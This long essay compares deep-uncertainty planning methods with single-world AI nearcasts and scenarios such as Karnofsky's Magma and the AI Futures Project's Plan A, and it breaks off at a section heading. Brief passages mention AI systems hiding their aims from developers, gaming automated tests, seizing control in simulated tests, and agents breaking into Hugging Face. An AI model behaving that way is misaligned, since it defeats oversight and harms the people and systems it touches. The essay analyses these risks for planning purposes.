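# Decision making under deep uncertainty compared with planning for a single assumed AI future

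## Deep uncertainty and the problem of planning for advanced AI

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for choosing what to do when the people involved cannot agree on a forecast, or even on the model that should produce one. Practitioners look for strategies that do acceptably across many possible futures, or that planners can change as events unfold. Water and climate planners developed many of these methods because a reservoir or a sea wall has to serve for decades in a climate that nobody can specify in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has increasingly drawn on these ideas over twenty-five years, as Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues recount in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). In contrast, people planning for AI safety often assume one concrete near-term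 world and work out what they would do in it.

Both ways of planning are meant to help people make decisions about advanced AI when experts show no sign of agreeing in time. A foundation that funds AI safety has to decide this year whether to train researchers for the 2030s or pay for quick work on the systems that companies already run. A laboratory has to decide how much testing a model needs before release. A government has to decide whether to license developers, press for a pause or hold off, which is also a decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that loose definitions explain only part of the dispute. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

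### What the experts disagree about

Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the industrial revolution within a decade. Takeoff is the passage from AI that can do the work of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures takeoff from the full automation of coding. A takeoff could last months or decades. Those who expect a short one point to a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

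Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, a sharp change from their August forecasts. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence was an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

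Others read the same assessment differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but then grew doubtful. He thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of the speed-up as AI assistance does. He also objects that METR measured the pace of AI research, which leaves open whether automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence. A shortage of data from other fields could slow that progress. A better measurement of Anthropic's current pace would not settle this dispute about takeoff.

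The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, gives a much later date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree, the median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave 2047.

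Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from timing and definitions. The panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's assessment, and its definition required a system on commercial sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Definitions can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But definitions cannot account for the whole gap. In skill, the panel's AGI has to match only the 90th percentile of human professionals, which is a lower bar than beating the top experts, and the panel still put it more than twenty years later.

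### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer does not know which customers will crash next year, but it has millions of past claims and a settled understanding of what causes accidents, and everyone in the business accepts money as the measure of loss. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the model, the probabilities and the values are not in dispute.

Uncertainty becomes deep when one or more of those supports is missing. By the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, experts or stakeholders then do not know, or cannot agree on:

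- the model, meaning how the main forces in the system affect one another;
- the probabilities of the model's uncertain inputs;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

A city that wants a reservoir to last until 2100 faces deep uncertainty. Its climate models may disagree about whether the region will get wetter or drier, nobody can put a defensible probability on how many people will live there in 2080, and farmers and anglers want different things from the river. Other cases fall between this one and the insurer's. Sometimes planners can rank the possible futures without putting numbers on them, sometimes they can list them but not rank them, and sometimes they have good reason to think the list is incomplete.

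Advanced AI is in dispute on all three counts. The dates above show the dispute over probabilities. On the model, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, found foreign policy specialists almost evenly split. 46% expect that only a few actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to manage it, and few chose anything in between. The Council's analysts suspect that respondents hold two incompatible pictures of the technology. In one, progress keeps coming from larger models, more data and more computing power, and so stays expensive; in the other, new algorithms or chips make frontier AI small and cheap. The respondents are not AI researchers, so the split is poor evidence about the technology, but it suggests that the people who advise governments will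 be working from two different models.

People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but make different choices, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

### Predict, then act

In the usual predict-then-act approach, analysts build the best model they can, use it to derive a best-estimate future or an agreed set of probabilities, and recommend the strategy that does best on that basis. This works well for the insurer, but under deep uncertainty it tends to fail through deadlock or overconfidence.

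Deadlock arises because the recommendation depends on the prediction, so anyone who dislikes the recommendation has a reason to attack the prediction. Robert Lempert, who has developed DMDU methods at RAND for more than two decades, described this pattern to Scientia (2018), with climate change as his leading case: in a diverse society, people embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer. AI policy could have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their 2027 forecast that a pause in frontier development is extremely urgent. Opponents of a pause will look harder for flaws in that forecast than supporters will. The two sides may then argue for months about rates of acceleration without discussing whether a pause would be worthwhile if the date were 2032.

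When everyone agrees on a forecast, the danger is overconfidence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. A plan based on the tournament's best estimate would have made no provision for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Nearly every group had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all, while leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. These errors do not show that planners should simply bring all their dates forward, because they would still be relying on a single best estimate,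 which could turn out to be too early.

The critics of predict-then-act are largely the people who built the alternatives to it, and their criticism is limited in scope. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, objects that prediction-based tools can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty, an objection that does not apply to the insurer. No one in this debate proposes ignoring forecasts either. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near future, but they advise against optimising around a single date. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), proposed asking which actions today will serve long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring.

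### Futures, strategies and regret

To compare strategies without first settling on a forecast, planners need to separate what they control from what they do not. A future is a complete set of values for everything the planner does not control. "AI progresses quickly" is too vague to count. "Automated AI research arrives in 2027, takeoff lasts a year, and two companies lead" is closer, but a full specification would also fix every other outside factor that affects the result. A strategy is the set of actions being evaluated, including any later changes the planner has prepared. The outcome is what happens when strategy s is carried out in future f, and U(s, f) is the value of that outcome.

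Where the line falls between the future and strategy depends on who is planning. An industry-wide slowdown is part of the future for a small foundation, which can do little about it, but it is partly a matter of strategy for the United States government. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown therefore means something different to each. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

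Regret measures how much a strategy loses, in one future, by comparison with the best strategy that was available there:

R(s, f) = max over s′ of U(s′, f) − U(s, f)

Here s′ ranges over all the available strategies. Suppose that the foundation can put its money into quick work on present systems, into long training of researchers, or half into each, and that transformative AI comes either early or late. With invented values out of 100, and regret in brackets:

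| | Quick work | Long training | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes early | 80 (0) | 20 (60) | 60 (20) |
| AI comes late | 40 (50) | 90 (0) | 70 (20) |

If AI comes late, the best available result is 90 and quick work yields 40, so its regret is 50. An even split isn't the best choice in either future, but its regret never exceeds 20, compared with up to 50 for quick work and 60 for long training. This makes it a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures though it may be best in none. Splitting the money does not guarantee this. If each half were too small to achieve much, and the split scored 25 in both futures, its regret would reach 65, the highest of the three.

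Someone willing to use probabilities can use the same table to work out how much the dispute over dates matters. If p is the probability that AI comes early, the expected values are 40 + 40p for quick work, 90 − 70p for long training and 70 − 10p for the mixture. Quick work has the highest expected value when p is above three fifths, long training when p is below one third, and the mixture in between. Two trustees who put p at 40% and 55% don't need to settle their disagreement, since both should split the money. If they put it at 20% and 70%, the dispute affects the decision, because the first should fund long training and the second quick work.

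Calculating regret does not require probabilities, but it does require U, so disagreements about values carry over into the results. Regret also depends on which strategies are available. Adding an emergency programme that would score 100 if AI comes early raises the regret of each existing strategy in that future by 20, even though those strategies have not changed.

A satisficing planner sets a threshold and seeks results above it instead of the highest possible result. With a threshold of 50, only the half-and-half option passes in both futures. With a threshold of 75, that option fails in both, while each of the other two passes in one. The planner therefore has to defend the threshold, much as a forecaster has to defend a date. Mowshowitz applies a rough test of this kind to AI plans. He rejects a plan that presumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also one that counts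 on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer.

### Four ways to plan

People who accept that the uncertainty is deep plan for it in four ways. Some assume a single near-term world and work out in detail what to do in it, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, calls nearcasting. Practitioners of DMDU run strategies through many simulated futures to see where they fail, as in Robust Decision Making, or draw up staged plans that change course when set conditions arise. Others assign probabilities to the futures, even rough ones, and concentrate on those that are both likely and open to their influence. Still others write a handful of scenarios and look for policies that suit all of them. These planners disagree about whether the methods used in water and climate planning can work for AI without an accepted simulation of AI research, comparable to the ones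 engineers have for river basins. They also disagree about whether warning signs can come early enough to be useful, since AI changes within months and a law or research programme may take years to have any effect.

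## The case for planning inside one assumed near-term world

Few concrete steps make sense in every future that AI might bring, so a plan meant to cover all of them tends to be vague. Single-world planning, which works out what to do if one described future holds, may instead produce a specific plan that doesn't fit what happens. Its practitioners know that events will depart from the future they describe, but describing it lets them ask who acts next, with what tools, and how long each step takes. The two main trials of this approach in AI safety are Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast and the much longer scenarios of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

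### Karnofsky's nearcast

Karnofsky's problem was that an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop may do harm under another. For example, a grant that helps a careful AI company grow reduces the danger if the main threat is a reckless developer building advanced AI first, but adds to it if the main threat is the race itself, because the company becomes another fast competitor. To choose, the funder needs to know how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. That is hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away and may come from methods nobody has invented.

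He therefore fixed the date and the methods. A nearcast answers strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, in which election analysts estimate who would win if the vote were held now, an easier question than who will win on the day. Karnofsky's assumed world centres on an invented company called Magma, which he borrowed from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra, and it has these features:

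- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year, and have not already done so by accident.
- They train it by human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of work, and it adjusts until it reliably earns approval.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without expecting a competitor to deploy a similar, less safe one in that time. Either it is well ahead, or its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.
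- Nobody can say much about what goes on inside a model.
- Little else has changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not fully automated science, and the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year.

The funder's large question breaks into smaller ones inside this world. Magma might deploy a system that turns out to be misaligned and causes a catastrophe, or it might wait so long that someone less careful deploys one first. In Karnofsky's outline, Magma aligns its own systems, uses them to help stop or defend against other people's misaligned ones, and then deploys. Each part raises practical problems that someone could start on now. For instance, Magma could test whether a system takes an apparent chance to seize control of a simulated environment. Every month spent on such tests lowers the risk from Magma's own system and raises the risk from everyone else's, so its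 leaders at least know which risks they have to compare.

People who assume the same near-term world can still disagree about how it turns out. Two people who later worked through the Magma case in detail assumed the same company, training method and number of months to work with, yet they put the chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. A nearcast removes the dispute about dates but leaves the arguably harder one about how AI systems behave and which safety techniques would work on them.

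Karnofsky offered several reasons for starting with a nearcast. Once planners know what they would do if transformative AI came soon, they can ask which differences between that world and a later one should change the answer. A nearcast also directs their attention to the worlds that leave the least time to react, where advance thinking is most valuable. Finally, planners who repeat the exercise every year or two can see which recommendations survive as the world changes, whereas they could check very little of a plan for AI thirty years away for a long time. Karnofsky considered this one of the few feedback loops available, though he would not call it a good one.

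He also admitted that he was deliberately assuming a faster takeoff than he expected. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks ordinary, takeoff must be very fast. He accepted this distortion because a few momentous decisions are easier to think about than a long series of small ones, such as whether to release, for the twentieth time that year, a system slightly more dangerous than the last. He planned to work out the simple case first and relax the assumption afterwards.

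Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most reliable knowledge has come from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. But he thought the evidence against such reasoning was weaker than critics suppose, partly because past futurists seldom put probabilities on their predictions. Planners still have to judge which features of an imagined world to bet on. It is reasonable to predict that the planet will warm over several decades, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next month. Karnofsky's rule of thumb was to trust predictions about what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will adopt.

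### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project uses an imagined world mainly to find faults in policies. Its method, described in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, is to take a proposal and try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, but a plausible story is only a minimum requirement.

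Some proposals turn out to be empty when their supporters try to describe them. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of advanced AI may discover that they have little in mind beyond approval of democracy. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. The case for job retraining draws on earlier waves of automation, after which displaced workers found new kinds of work. A writer who works through a scenario in which AI can do all knowledge work has to move office workers into manual trades, or into jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are, and how long automated researchers would need to solve robotics and automate the manual ones too.

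The essayist Gwern asked what would come after the United States beat China to advanced AI. Suppose the United States gets there a year ahead, and China responds with an emergency programme of its own. The United States could use the year to sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth and do nothing. These are very different policies, and a call to beat China does not specify which to follow.

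Ignored incentives are harder to spot. Two countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing each other, so each will probably look for ways around it. If both simply comply in a story, the writer has made an optimistic assumption and may not have noticed. To catch such assumptions, the group also runs tabletop exercises in which each player pursues the interests of an assigned role. One reader objected that governments often act on pride or whim, citing American tariffs. The group had partly allowed for this by letting actors in a scenario depart from their interests if the writer gives an explicit reason. But the story then depends on a guess about a few leaders' temperaments, which is more like predicting a particular event than a general pattern.

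The group's example of a policy that misses the main problem is making AI companies legally liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, a leading American company uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty-fold, without being sure that the system is aligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or shut Agent-4 down and lose its lead. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it hardly affects this decision. Supporters can reply that liability is meant to address the misuse of products on sale. The group accepts that reply and asks for a scenario about misuse, so that the two sides can argue about which scenario is more plausible. For modest policies, it also suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events before the policy made any difference.

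Planning inside one assumed world makes arguments more concrete. It also brings back the weakness of predict-then-act, because it gives people who dislike a policy a reason to call the scenario behind it implausible.

The best evidence that the method works is that it changed its inventors' minds. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the agreement, they saw that neither side could rely on it without a way to check the other's data centres, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, naming it after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. Verification then became a higher priority in their real-world work. A policy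 paper could have recommended both a treaty and verification research without showing that the research has to start years before the treaty.

How many years depends on the lead time, the gap between deciding on an action and its taking effect. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of the new scenario, puts it at one to two years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. For a treaty in 2029, the work would have to begin by about 2027. If AI research is automated during 2027, a programme begun in December 2026 would deliver its first equipment between December 2027 and December 2028, which is probably too late. The schedule therefore doesn't hold if the date changes, though the steps would stay in the same order.

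### Plan A

The finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It follows a single path that its authors recommend and do not predict. They let the American government make wise choices and then try to forecast how everyone else would respond, including Chinese attempts to cheat. Without intervention, AI research in this world would become fully automated in 2030. Alarming advances persuade Washington that it is losing control, and in 2029 the two governments agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. The agreement works roughly as follows:

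1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centres. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move those chips to licensed sites that each side may inspect, with devices that reveal what the chips are doing.
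4. Companies publish their AI research, so that dozens of firms around the world catch up, and the two governments raise a common ceiling on capability in step.
5. In the mid-2030s they halt at about the level of the best human experts and set those systems, under close guard, to work on alignment.
6. They allow superintelligence in 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded.

The detail gives reasons for the length of the slowdown. Treaties break down, so the parties cannot wait forever. The 1.5% of chips that a cheating government might hide could be enough to produce a dangerous system in somewhat over ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train such a system on equipment too small to find. A plan that only called for AI to slow down would give no basis for choosing between three years and thirty.

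It also exposed a hazard in the plan. The world keeps building data centres during a ten-year slowdown, so if the agreement collapses, the race restarts with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The proposed remedy is for the parties to be able to destroy the new centres if that happens. Tom Davidson, a critic, compares the extra capacity to dry tinder. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, concedes in *Plan A* (2026) that a version which limits computing power more and algorithms less might deal with the problem better, and would be easier to enforce.

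In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said that he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Describing a recommended path can be worthwhile at such odds if doing so makes the path more likely, or if parts of it are useful elsewhere. Some parts probably are, such as verification hardware, which a government might want for several kinds of agreement. Kokotajlo estimates that the first such hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

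Other parts changed quickly. By late July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. On 5 August, less than four weeks after the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

The central premise has since gained a little support. Donald Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). That month the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. But China's record of the meeting gives little detail, the journal did not call for slowing down, and mutual inspection of data centres is a much larger step than agreeing to guardrails.

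### If AI progress slows

Alexander wrote that if AI is heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and none of this matters. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten thought it would matter a good deal. One wanted to know how the ideal plan would change if AI's ability to improve itself stalled or slowed, and found too little about this in the scenario. Others pointed out that imposing a slowdown on a merely useful technology would delay its benefits and give officials lasting power over who may use computing equipment.

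These complaints stem from a conflict that people who regard AI as a normal technology have stressed. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands may help contain a superintelligence, but it worsens monopoly and the abuse of power if no superintelligence is coming. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. Plan A may therefore be good under one theory and harmful under another, which is the difficulty that led Karnofsky to nearcasting.

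The authors have answered parts of this. They asked Alexander to stress that the timetable is provisional and that they would recommend going slower or faster as evidence came in. Kokotajlo says the halt could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. On stalled progress, he observes that people have repeatedly announced that deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that researchers got past each named barrier within a couple of years. That is a fair reason to think a stall unlikely, but a government would still need to know what to do with an inspection regime if progress did stall. Nor does a flexible timetable inside the treaty help a government decide whether to sign it.

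Readers offered a better defence, which is that governments in the story act only after a series of frightening advances, so there is no treaty if AI stalls early. One sceptic about superintelligence accepted the plan for this reason. Another offered to support some international controls if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. Such a condition would avoid most of the plan's burdens if AI progressed slowly. But the verification programme and the tracing of chips have to come before the crisis, so governments would take on those burdens even then. The sceptic's thresholds might also be reached too late for the authors, who fear that companies will automate their own research before they automate much else.

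### The 2022 assumptions in late 2026

After four years, we can compare the world Karnofsky assumed with what happened. He never offered it as a forecast, so a wrong assumption does not refute him, but it matters where his advice to Magma depends on it.

His broad assumption about training has held, since developers still use deep learning and models still gain ability by trial and error. But the feedback has changed, and human approval is now one signal among several. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Wiblin (2026) calls the first reasoning models, work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train models of this kind heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass a test. A model trained on approval may learn to please its judges, while one trained on automatic tests may learn to pass them without doing what its developers wanted.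 Advice to Magma about improving its human judges has therefore lost some of its value, but advice about any gap between what training rewards and what people want is still as useful as it was.

Karnofsky was somewhat too pessimistic about insight into models. Reasoning models write out much of their working in ordinary language, which developers can monitor, and Plan A relies on such monitoring. But Alexander warns that competition could push companies towards systems whose working nobody can read. Rodriguez mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and asked Kokotajlo why companies could not simply correct failures as they appeared. Kokotajlo replied that the most worrying failures would not appear in time, because a capable system that understood its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Magma's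 leaders would know more today than in 2022, but they still could not rule out hidden goals.

Magma's comfortable position looks much less realistic. The AI Futures Project names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as competitors in the race, and expects the winner to have only a small lead. METR's study of Anthropic cannot settle whether the lead will be small, because its evidence comes from inside one company. If AI that speeds up research also speeds up its own improvement, the first company to have it might pull far ahead, but the gap stays the same if its rivals have made the same gains.

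Even a company with a small lead might be able to delay, because Karnofsky also allowed for rivals who are equally cautious. The AI Futures Project expects no unilateral slowdown from the leader either. Waiting also now means giving up more progress. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimates that the combined test score of Anthropic's internal models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. At those rates, a six-month wait used to give up 7 to 8 points and now gives up 14 to 15. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will probably take more than a year. The 6 to 24 months of possible delay now looks like the weakest of the 2022 assumptions, and Magma's plan depends on it most, because every test and correction takes time. Plan A can be read as an attempt to create by treaty the delay that Karnofsky assumed.

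He also assumed that Magma's leaders would know when they were about a year away. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for that conclusion. A company's leaders may therefore have good reasons that outsiders cannot check. Magma could act on such reasons because it decided alone, but a delay that needs the consent of rivals or governments would require convincing them too.

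The rest of the world has stayed fairly ordinary, as Karnofsky supposed. AI companies have grown very fast. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the whole economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. The approach to transformative AI, however, looks more gradual than in the nearcast. If METR is right, AI was already making research much faster well before it could replace researchers. In that case, developers face the long series of smaller decisions that Karnofsky set aside because it was harder to picture.

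### How the forecast dates moved

The dates attached to these scenarios have moved a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records the forecasts through January 2026, and the group's April update continues the record. The table gives each forecaster's median date, by which they saw a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April figures apply the group's reported shift of about a year and a half.

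| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Neither man's median was 2027, even when *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in an added note that 2027 was the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. *AI 2027* therefore described the most likely year, even though its authors thought the event would more likely than not come later.

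The dates moved later during 2025 partly because events were slower than the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on a standard programming test to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction, and most of their predictions about how people would use AI were on schedule. Lifland had also found errors in his forecasting model. Wider opinion shifted in a similar way. Wiblin recalls that short forecasts became popular across the AI world after the first reasoning models appeared, but that by late 2025 people expected AI to take longer than they had before those models.

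In April 2026 the forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. They had estimated that the length of programming task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo revised the doubling time to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length at which he thought AI could take over a company's coding, from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

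By August they had a further method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. If programmers now work u times as fast as they would without AI, if full automation corresponds to U times, and if the gain doubles every d months, the wait is

T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

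Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. These give a ratio of 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to reach, so the forecast date is May 2028. He treated u = 1.04 as something like a lower bound, after a METR study that found small gains. That figure lengthens the period to about 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by about two years depending on how much AI helps programmers today, which people can measure in principle but still dispute.

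After the three forecasters combined this with their other methods, their median dates for full coding automation were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's range was wide, with a 10% chance before June 2027 and a 10% chance after October 2070.

The November update followed within three months. According to METR's more exact figure, Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, and so estimated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. By that estimate, AI was contributing to research at a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Under the most aggressive of their own August models, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

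METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When its analysts changed their assumptions about how hard the test questions were, they got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and a result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Mowshowitz lists other people who became more alarmed in the same weeks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of them were responding to METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

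A foundation that reset its plans whenever Kokotajlo's median moved would have postponed them by more than two years during 2025 and then brought them forward again. No training programme could run on a schedule that changed so much. Karnofsky's form of the method, nearcasting, avoids this problem because it involves working out what to do if transformative AI comes soon, regardless of how likely that is. But someone still has to decide how much money to spend on the resulting plan, and that decision does depend on the probability.

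The updates also show that his feedback loop has so far worked only for the forecasts. Forecasters who wrote down figures discovered within a year which were too high and which were too low, and they now know a good deal about the pace of AI. Nobody has had a comparable check on the policies, so the forecasters know almost nothing from experience about whether a verified pause would hold.

### Anchoring and the simulation heuristic

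Anyone who spends a year describing one world in detail will find it easier to imagine than the alternatives, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. It strengthens anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a first estimate. Yet each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less probable. If a scenario needs ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

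The AI Futures Project raised this objection itself, calling anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. It also noted that a narrative has no natural way to show degrees of confidence, since no novelist would write that the government nationalises the industry "with 38% probability". The group puts such information in footnotes and supplements, but several newspapers still implied that it had been confident about 2027. They then reported that it had retreated, comparing its old most likely year with a newer median. In November 2025 the group added its note to the scenario to prevent this misunderstanding.

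The authors changed their dates so often that they do not seem to have anchored on one, but they may have anchored on a sequence of events. In both *AI 2027* and Plan A's account of what happens without a treaty, companies automate their own research, the United States and China race, and superintelligence follows soon after. The Japanese site TIMEWELL explains that the scenarios were deliberately given different starting dates to span the group's uncertainty: 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast when work on the first began, and 2030 was Larsen's when work on the second began. That range is narrow compared with the wider field, where forecasts differ by decades.

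Kokotajlo's record is the best argument for taking his scenarios seriously. In 2021 he published a scenario of the following five years, and Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. This shows a detailed story can be right in outline. But Alexander is a colleague of Kokotajlo's, and people went back to this scenario because it had done well. A fair test would include the detailed scenarios from the same period that people have since forgotten.

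The group's remedy for anchoring is to write more scenarios, with different starting conditions and branches, and to prefer policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. The authors of *AI 2027* planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to their own story. Larsen defends the concrete method against the obvious next suggestion, which is to design one plan for many futures from the start. Most rival proposals already try to fit many futures, he argues, and this makes them harder to assess, because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one world, and contradictions can stay hidden. He would like to see a large set of competing scenarios, including:

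- an indefinite halt to frontier AI;
- strict domestic regulation first, with a treaty later if it proves necessary;
- limits on each country's stock of AI chips, modelled on arms control;
- a single international project, with all others kept well behind it.

These four differ much more in their response than in the world they assume, since all of them respond to AI that is advancing dangerously fast. Larsen also invites scenarios that change any of Plan A's assumptions. A scenario in which automated research stalls for a decade would directly address the readers' complaint.

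Labour limits how many detailed scenarios a team can write. *AI 2040* took most of the AI Futures Project team's time for a year, according to its announcement, and ten uncertainties with only two possible answers each combine into 1,024 worlds. The group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none. Short scenarios would allow more variety, but with less of the detail that revealed the need for verification.

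## The case for testing strategies against many simulated futures

Analysts using Robust Decision Making (RDM) run a proposed strategy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to improve it. No team could write out 1,024 detailed scenarios, but a computer can run that many simulations quickly, and a laptop is enough for many studies. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents RDM as a way to make better decisions without first making better predictions. RDM needs a model that turns assumptions about the future into results, but the people involved don't have to agree on which assumptions are right.

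### Models that explore

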